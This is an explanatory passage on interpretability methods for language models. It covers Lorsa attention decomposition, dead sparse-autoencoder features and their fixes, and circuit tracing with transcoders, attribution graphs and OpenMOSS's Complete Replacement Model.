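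Lorsa can also be used to estimate how common attention superposition is. For each Lorsa head in Pythia, He and colleagues calculated how much of the output came from each original head, then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of that output. The preprint's main text states that about 25% of Lorsa heads span several original heads, but in the appendix it cites, about half need one original head, a quarter need two, and a quarter need three or more. The ICLR abstract gives no percentage, and Papernotes' summary of that version repeats the 25%.

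Half is the better-supported figure because it follows from the full distribution. The 25% figure may mistakenly include only one of the two quarters. Either figure depends on the cutoff, which counts a Lorsa head as spanning at least two original heads even if one of them accounts for 85% of its output.

### Shared circuits and missing pieces

Sharing QK circuits makes it harder to explain why a particular head attends to a token, because that head shares its circuit with 127 others. The heads in some groups have related functions, while those in other groups show no obvious connection. The groups can also be much larger. OpenMOSS suggests setting the number of QK circuits to the number of heads in the original layer times the expansion factor, but allows as few as the original number of heads. Its example configuration for Qwen3-1.7B uses this minimum of 16 circuits for 65,536 Lorsa heads,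 so 4,096 heads share each circuit.

Lorsa also reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an SAE. Some gap is expected, since the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa must compute it from the layer's input. The two methods' errors tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. He et al. suspect that both methods miss something about how the model represents information, perhaps very rare features or parts that are not sparse at all.

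Like the SAEs, Lorsa decomposes one layer at a time, so it would miss a unit that spans several layers. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that shape the attention of heads in later layers, although they did recover an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer.

Finally, most Lorsa heads were inactive despite a search for better training settings, so much of the module's large size was wasted. Most features in SAEs trained on attention outputs were also inactive. SAEs of the same size had few inactive features when trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream, which suggested that attention outputs differ in some way.

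### Why attention features die

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found such a difference. Although an attention output in Llama has 4,096 numbers, most of its variation lies in far fewer directions. They measured this using effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in a set of activations and gives each a singular value σ_k, which reflects how much the activations vary along it. With p_k as σ_k divided by the sum of all the singular values,

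effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, their effective rank would be 4,096. If they varied in only two directions, with singular values of 3 and 1, it would be about 1.75.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama, the top 39% of directions were enough to recover 99% of the language-model performance lost by deleting the attention output, while the same recovery for the MLP output took the top 95%.

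Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as universal, but their appendix contains two exceptions. Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in all six of the appendix's additional cases, but the residual stream has a still lower rank in two of them: Qwen3-4B on general text (990, against 1,122 for attention) and Qwen3-8B on code (2,000, against 2,410).

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to overlap between the directions in which different heads write. This fits attention superposition, since heads that share a unit have to write in similar directions. Wang and colleagues' measurements also show that the matrix combining the heads' outputs compresses them further.

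Wang and colleagues examined the Llama Scope SAEs to see whether effective rank was related to dead features, which they define as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. All the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs had low effective rank, and the SAEs trained on them had the most dead features. New SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 64 showed the same pattern. At layer 7, 76% of features were dead on attention outputs, compared with 0.06% on the residual stream.

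Their explanation is that an SAE's features normally start in random directions. If the activations occupy only part of the space, many features start out poorly matched to the data, and they tend to stay that way because TopK gives inactive features no gradient.

### Starting in the right place

Active Subspace Initialization changes only the features' starting directions. Wang and colleagues run a singular value decomposition on a sample of activations and keep the leading directions, usually 768 of the 4,096. They then generate random feature directions as usual, project them onto this subspace, and copy the result into the encoder. Training is unrestricted, so features can leave the subspace.

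The new initialisation cut the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4 in an SAE with 32,768 features for Llama's middle-layer attention output. The usual remedy, an auxiliary loss that revives dead features, left 55 dead. Reconstruction improved less, with the normalised error falling from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for the auxiliary loss. The features were about as easy to interpret as before. In a blind rating of 50 features from each SAE, 31 had a clear pattern with the new initialisation and 30 without it.

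At a million features, the new starting point alone left many features dead. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to Adam, which keeps updating a feature's running averages while the feature is inactive. When the feature finally fires, the outdated averages can make the update the wrong size. SparseAdam updates the weights and averages only for active features. Together, the new starting point and SparseAdam reduced dead features from 87% to under 1%.

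The method does little for activations that already fill most of the space. It also failed when K started high and fell during training, the schedule Llama Scope used. In related experiments with JumpReLU, features drifted out of the subspace while too many were active. So OpenMOSS's example configuration for Lorsa keeps K at 256 from the beginning.

Adapting the method to Lorsa takes more work because a Lorsa head has both an input and an output direction. Wang and colleagues divided the 32,768 Lorsa heads for Llama's middle layer among the 32 original heads, giving each original head a group of 1,024. Each group starts with its original head's QK weights. Its value vectors start at random within the 128 main directions that the original head reads, and each output vector starts as what the original head would write in response to the corresponding value vector. Each Lorsa head therefore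 starts as part of an original head, and training can then change it.

This sharply reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction over both ordinary TopK training and the auxiliary loss. OpenMOSS's documentation now "highly" recommends starting from the original attention weights. The earlier experiment does not contradict this advice. It lowered the error by only 0.1 percentage points, but it copied only the QK weights, not the value and output vectors, and did not report dead heads.

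It is unresolved whether low rank causes features to die. Wang and colleagues call it a root cause in one place, but in their discussion they claim only a strong correlation and suggest that optimisation or competition between features could be responsible. The success of the new initialisation is some evidence for their explanation, especially as starting features in a random subspace of the same size made training worse. But rank cannot be the only factor. In SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 32, the effective ranks at layers 15 and 23 of the residual stream were almost identical (3,611 and 3,634), yet 46% of features died at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

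## Tracing circuits with transcoders and Lorsa

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa modules each describe one site in a model. To explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers have to connect features at different layers and tokens into a circuit, in which earlier features activate later ones and the last ones raise the score of the next token. Earlier circuit research mostly used whole attention heads and MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that most of these are hard to understand at a glance.

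OpenMOSS first tried to build circuits from SAE features in February 2024, using Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The team calculated from the weights how much each feature contributed to later ones. This avoided patching, then the usual way to find a circuit, which involves replacing an activation with one from another input and rerunning the model to see what changes. OpenMOSS says it also found an example of attention superposition during the project, fourteen months before Lorsa.

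### Linear computation graphs

If SAEs split each layer's output into features, the residual stream becomes a sum of feature directions, plus whatever the SAEs missed. Each feature then contributes separately to the output of any component that is linear in the residual stream, such as an attention head's OV circuit once the attention weights are known. An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on its output depends on which others are present.

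Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, got around this in GPT-2 Small by substituting transcoders for the MLP layers. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a transcoder feature t at the same token is

a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder direction, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. Only a_s depends on the prompt. If s is the main reason that t is active on one prompt, t will probably be active on other prompts that activate s, unless some other feature opposes it.

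A transcoder also has a non-linear step, but that step only determines whether a feature is active. With TopK, the formula holds for the set of features TopK selected, as *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes. A large enough change to s could alter the selection.

The resulting graph is far too big to read, so Ge and colleagues prune it. They score each node v by its effect on a chosen target t, which can be an output score or a feature in the middle of the model:

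attribution = a_v × ∂a_t/∂a_v

Standard pruning scores every node before discarding the low-scoring ones, so a surviving node's score may include influence that passes through discarded nodes. Hierarchical attribution works backwards from the target and removes each low-scoring node as it goes, so that node adds nothing to the scores of earlier nodes. Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". For the same number of nodes, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the output score.

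One of their circuits explains how GPT-2 repeats a word. In a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, a feature at the second "Web" promotes "M" as the next token. One feature at the first "M" supplies 35% of this feature's activation and seven related ones another 33%, mostly through one induction head in layer 5. The head attends to the first "M" because a "Web" feature at the second "Web" matches a "previous token was Web" feature at the first "M". This "previous token" feature comes mainly from a layer 2 head that attends to the previous token.

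Contributions can also be negative, so one feature can supply more than 100% of another's activation. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the main input to a feature for being inside square brackets is an opening-bracket feature. It supplies 104% of the activation at "1" and 314% at "3". The figure at "3" is presumably so large because of the closing bracket just before it.

Because the graph is linear, the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the graph's starting nodes. Ge and colleagues can therefore measure how much a circuit explains without deleting parts of the model. Deletion sometimes gives misleading results because other parts compensate. However, they remove the SAEs' errors before tracing, even though these errors affect the model's performance.

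### Anthropic's attribution graphs

For its 2025 attribution graphs, Anthropic replaced MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and kept the reconstruction errors. Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes two ways to use these transcoders. A full replacement model uses only their reconstructions of the MLP outputs. A local replacement model adds back what each reconstruction missed, so the MLP outputs exactly match the original ones. The corrections come from a single prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the local model is guaranteed to match the original only on that prompt.

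In the graph, each correction becomes an error node, which can influence later features but is itself unexplained. Researchers measure the effect of these nodes with a replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that does not pass through error nodes.

Anthropic also held the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the prompt. This makes every edge linear but leaves out why the model attended where it did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its report.

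This omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts, according to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The edge shows that the model attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly connects the letter B to the answer "B" without showing how the model chose B.

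To fix this, they split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as Ge's group had done, and calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. They found that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only within the QK circuits of selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. This is good evidence because the experiment changed Haiku itself, not a replacement model.

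Assigning edges to heads is difficult if the graph contains only transcoder features, because information can pass through any head, or none, in each layer between two features. With 16 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes, not counting the tokens they might pass through. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of attention, but edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear.

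### The Complete Replacement Model

OpenMOSS's solution is the Complete Replacement Model (CRM), introduced on 12 February 2026 in the post *Bridging the Attention Gap*. Lorsa modules replace the attention layers, so information can move between tokens only through Lorsa heads, each of which is a node in the graph alongside the transcoder features.

The edge formula for a transcoder feature stays the same. A Lorsa head at token i reads one number from each token j and weights it by attention, so the contribution of a feature s at token j is

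A_ij × a_s × (d_s · w_v)

where A_ij is the attention weight and w_v is the direction the head reads. If the source is itself a Lorsa head, a_s is that head's activation and d_s is its output direction. (Both formulas leave out the normalisation factors, which the graph treats as constants.)

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, illustrate CRM graphs with a prompt that Anthropic had made well known, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model can first identify the state as Texas. The following graph for that prompt and all its numbers are invented. Its one Lorsa head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5 and reads nothing from other tokens.

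| Edge | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature at "Dallas" → Lorsa head at "is" | 0.5 × 6 × 1 | 3 |
| Error node at "Dallas" → Lorsa head at "is" | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Lorsa head at "is" → "say Austin" feature at "is" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| "say a capital" feature at "is" → "say Austin" feature at "is" | 3 × 1 | 3 |

The "say Austin" feature has an activation of 5. The error node supplies a quarter of the Lorsa head's activation, so it contributes 0.5 of the 5, or 10%. An error has no activation or decoder direction, so its contribution is calculated by comparing the whole missing vector with the direction the head reads. In a CRM, the attention layers also need error nodes, because Lorsa reconstructs its layer imperfectly too.

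A graph with only transcoder features would have a single edge of strength 1.5 from "Texas" to "say Austin". The Lorsa node divides that edge into a step that fetches "Texas" and a step that uses it. It also gives researchers a specific attention pattern to explain.

QK tracing provides that explanation. The attention score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of the residual stream at its token. If both streams are sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

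score_ij = Σ_p Σ_q a_p a_q × (W_q d_p · W_k d_q) + terms for errors and biases

Here p is a feature at the current token i, q is a feature at the earlier token j, and W_q and W_k are the head's query and key weights. In the invented example, the score between "is" and "Dallas" might split up like this, with activations in brackets:

| | "city" at "Dallas" (3) | "Texas" at "Dallas" (6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
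| "say a capital" at "is" (3) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| "the word is" at "is" (1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The entries inside the table are pairwise contributions. The totals are marginal contributions, which combine a feature's effects with all its partners.

The table also shows that a graph with fixed attention can underestimate the effect of removing a feature. Its edges alone imply that removing "say a capital" would lower "say Austin" from 5 to 2. But this feature is also the main reason the head attends to "Dallas". Suppose one other token competes for attention with a constant score of 4.8. Without "say a capital", the score for "Dallas" falls to 0.3 and its attention weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.01. The head then fetches almost nothing, and "say Austin" falls nearly to zero.

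QK tracing explains an attention score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important cases in which features steer attention away from a token. Many models, including Qwen3, also rotate queries and keys by position, so the match between two features changes with the distance between the tokens.

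Tracing a Lorsa head explains an attention score that Lorsa learned to produce, whereas Kamath's method explains the scores of the model's original heads. Lorsa heads in the same group also share a QK circuit, so QK tracing gives the same list of feature pairs for each of them.

### Llama Scope 2 and circuit-tracer

The sparse models behind these graphs are called Llama Scope 2, although they are for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* lists them as an April 2026 release. Each Lorsa module has about 16,000 heads, eight times the length of Qwen's vectors, and 64 are active per token, according to Neuronpedia's *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*. The folder names suggest the transcoders have the same settings. If so, Qwen's 28 layers produce about 3,600 active nodes per token (28 × 64 × 2), and the graph for even a short prompt needs heavy pruning.

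Since 21 April 2026, anyone has been able to generate a CRM graph for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia's website. The graph shows transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a triangle shows the passages that most activate the head, with a z pattern marking the earlier tokens its activation came from. A side panel lists the largest marginal and pairwise contributions to the head's attention score. On the Dallas prompt, a user can therefore check which token a head drew on and which features contributed to its attention to that token.

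The main alternative is circuit-tracer, an open-source library for attribution graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led its development with Decode Research, and Anthropic announced it in May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. It covers more models and is also available through Neuronpedia. Version 0.2.0 added cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia points to public ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. By April 2026 the library could also load TopK transcoders that Meta researchers had trained.

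Circuit-tracer's transcoders for Qwen3 can be much larger than those in Llama Scope 2. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used a set with 163,840 features per layer, about ten times as many as a Lorsa module has heads. The standard method holds attention fixed, but it is probably the better choice for studying which concepts a model combines, especially in models other than Qwen3-1.7B. CRM graphs are more useful for explaining why the model picked one earlier token over another, as in multiple-choice questions.

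### Does the replacement compute the same way?

Replacing more of a model can introduce more error. Kamath and colleagues considered two methods similar to OpenMOSS's, one using a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and the other using SAEs on attention outputs alongside transcoders. They rejected both because errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. A CRM faces the same risk, and Lorsa reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an SAE does. Neuronpedia's announcement of the CRM graphs gives no replacement scores, so it does not show whether OpenMOSS has overcome the problem.

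Even a high score would not show that the replacement uses the same method as the original. In an online discussion of cross-layer transcoders, Georg Lange pointed out that two models can multiply numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. He thought this could remain true even on unfamiliar inputs. A local replacement model's match with the original is even weaker evidence, because its error terms force it to match on the prompt being studied.

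Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case. In these transcoders, an early feature can write directly to much later layers, so training for sparsity may favour a shortcut over the original model's intermediate steps. OpenMOSS's folder names suggest that Llama Scope 2 has a separate transcoder for each layer, which would avoid this shortcut.

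The best way to answer the general objection is to change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts, as Kamath's group did with "Sally". This test can support particular edges in a graph, but researchers have to repeat it for each circuit they want to rely on.

Another objection is that transcoders may be unnecessary. Work from January 2026 found circuits of ordinary MLP neurons that were as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the baseline was the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside the layer, and partly because the attribution method was noisier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, arguing that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

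This finding weakens part of Ge and colleagues' case for transcoders, which was that sparsity gives their features an interpretable basis that neurons lack. Neurons also belong to the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Transcoders could still be worthwhile if their features are easier to understand, which is possible even when sparsity and faithfulness are equal. Attention layers have no such neurons, so the finding does not remove the need for something like Lorsa.

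ACC++ might be an alternative to Lorsa for tracing attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes it as a way to trace attention in the original model from a single forward pass, without replacement models or patching. For a given pair of tokens, it finds the low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one to the other. This avoids the question of whether Lorsa's attention matches the model's own, but unlike Lorsa heads on Neuronpedia, these signals don't come with ready-made pages of example passages.

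Another option is to simplify the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections, then trains cross-layer transcoders on both versions and compares ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attention effects, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one case, five heads did what had taken more than forty in the original. Such circuits are much easier to read, but they belong to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may have reached the same answers differently.
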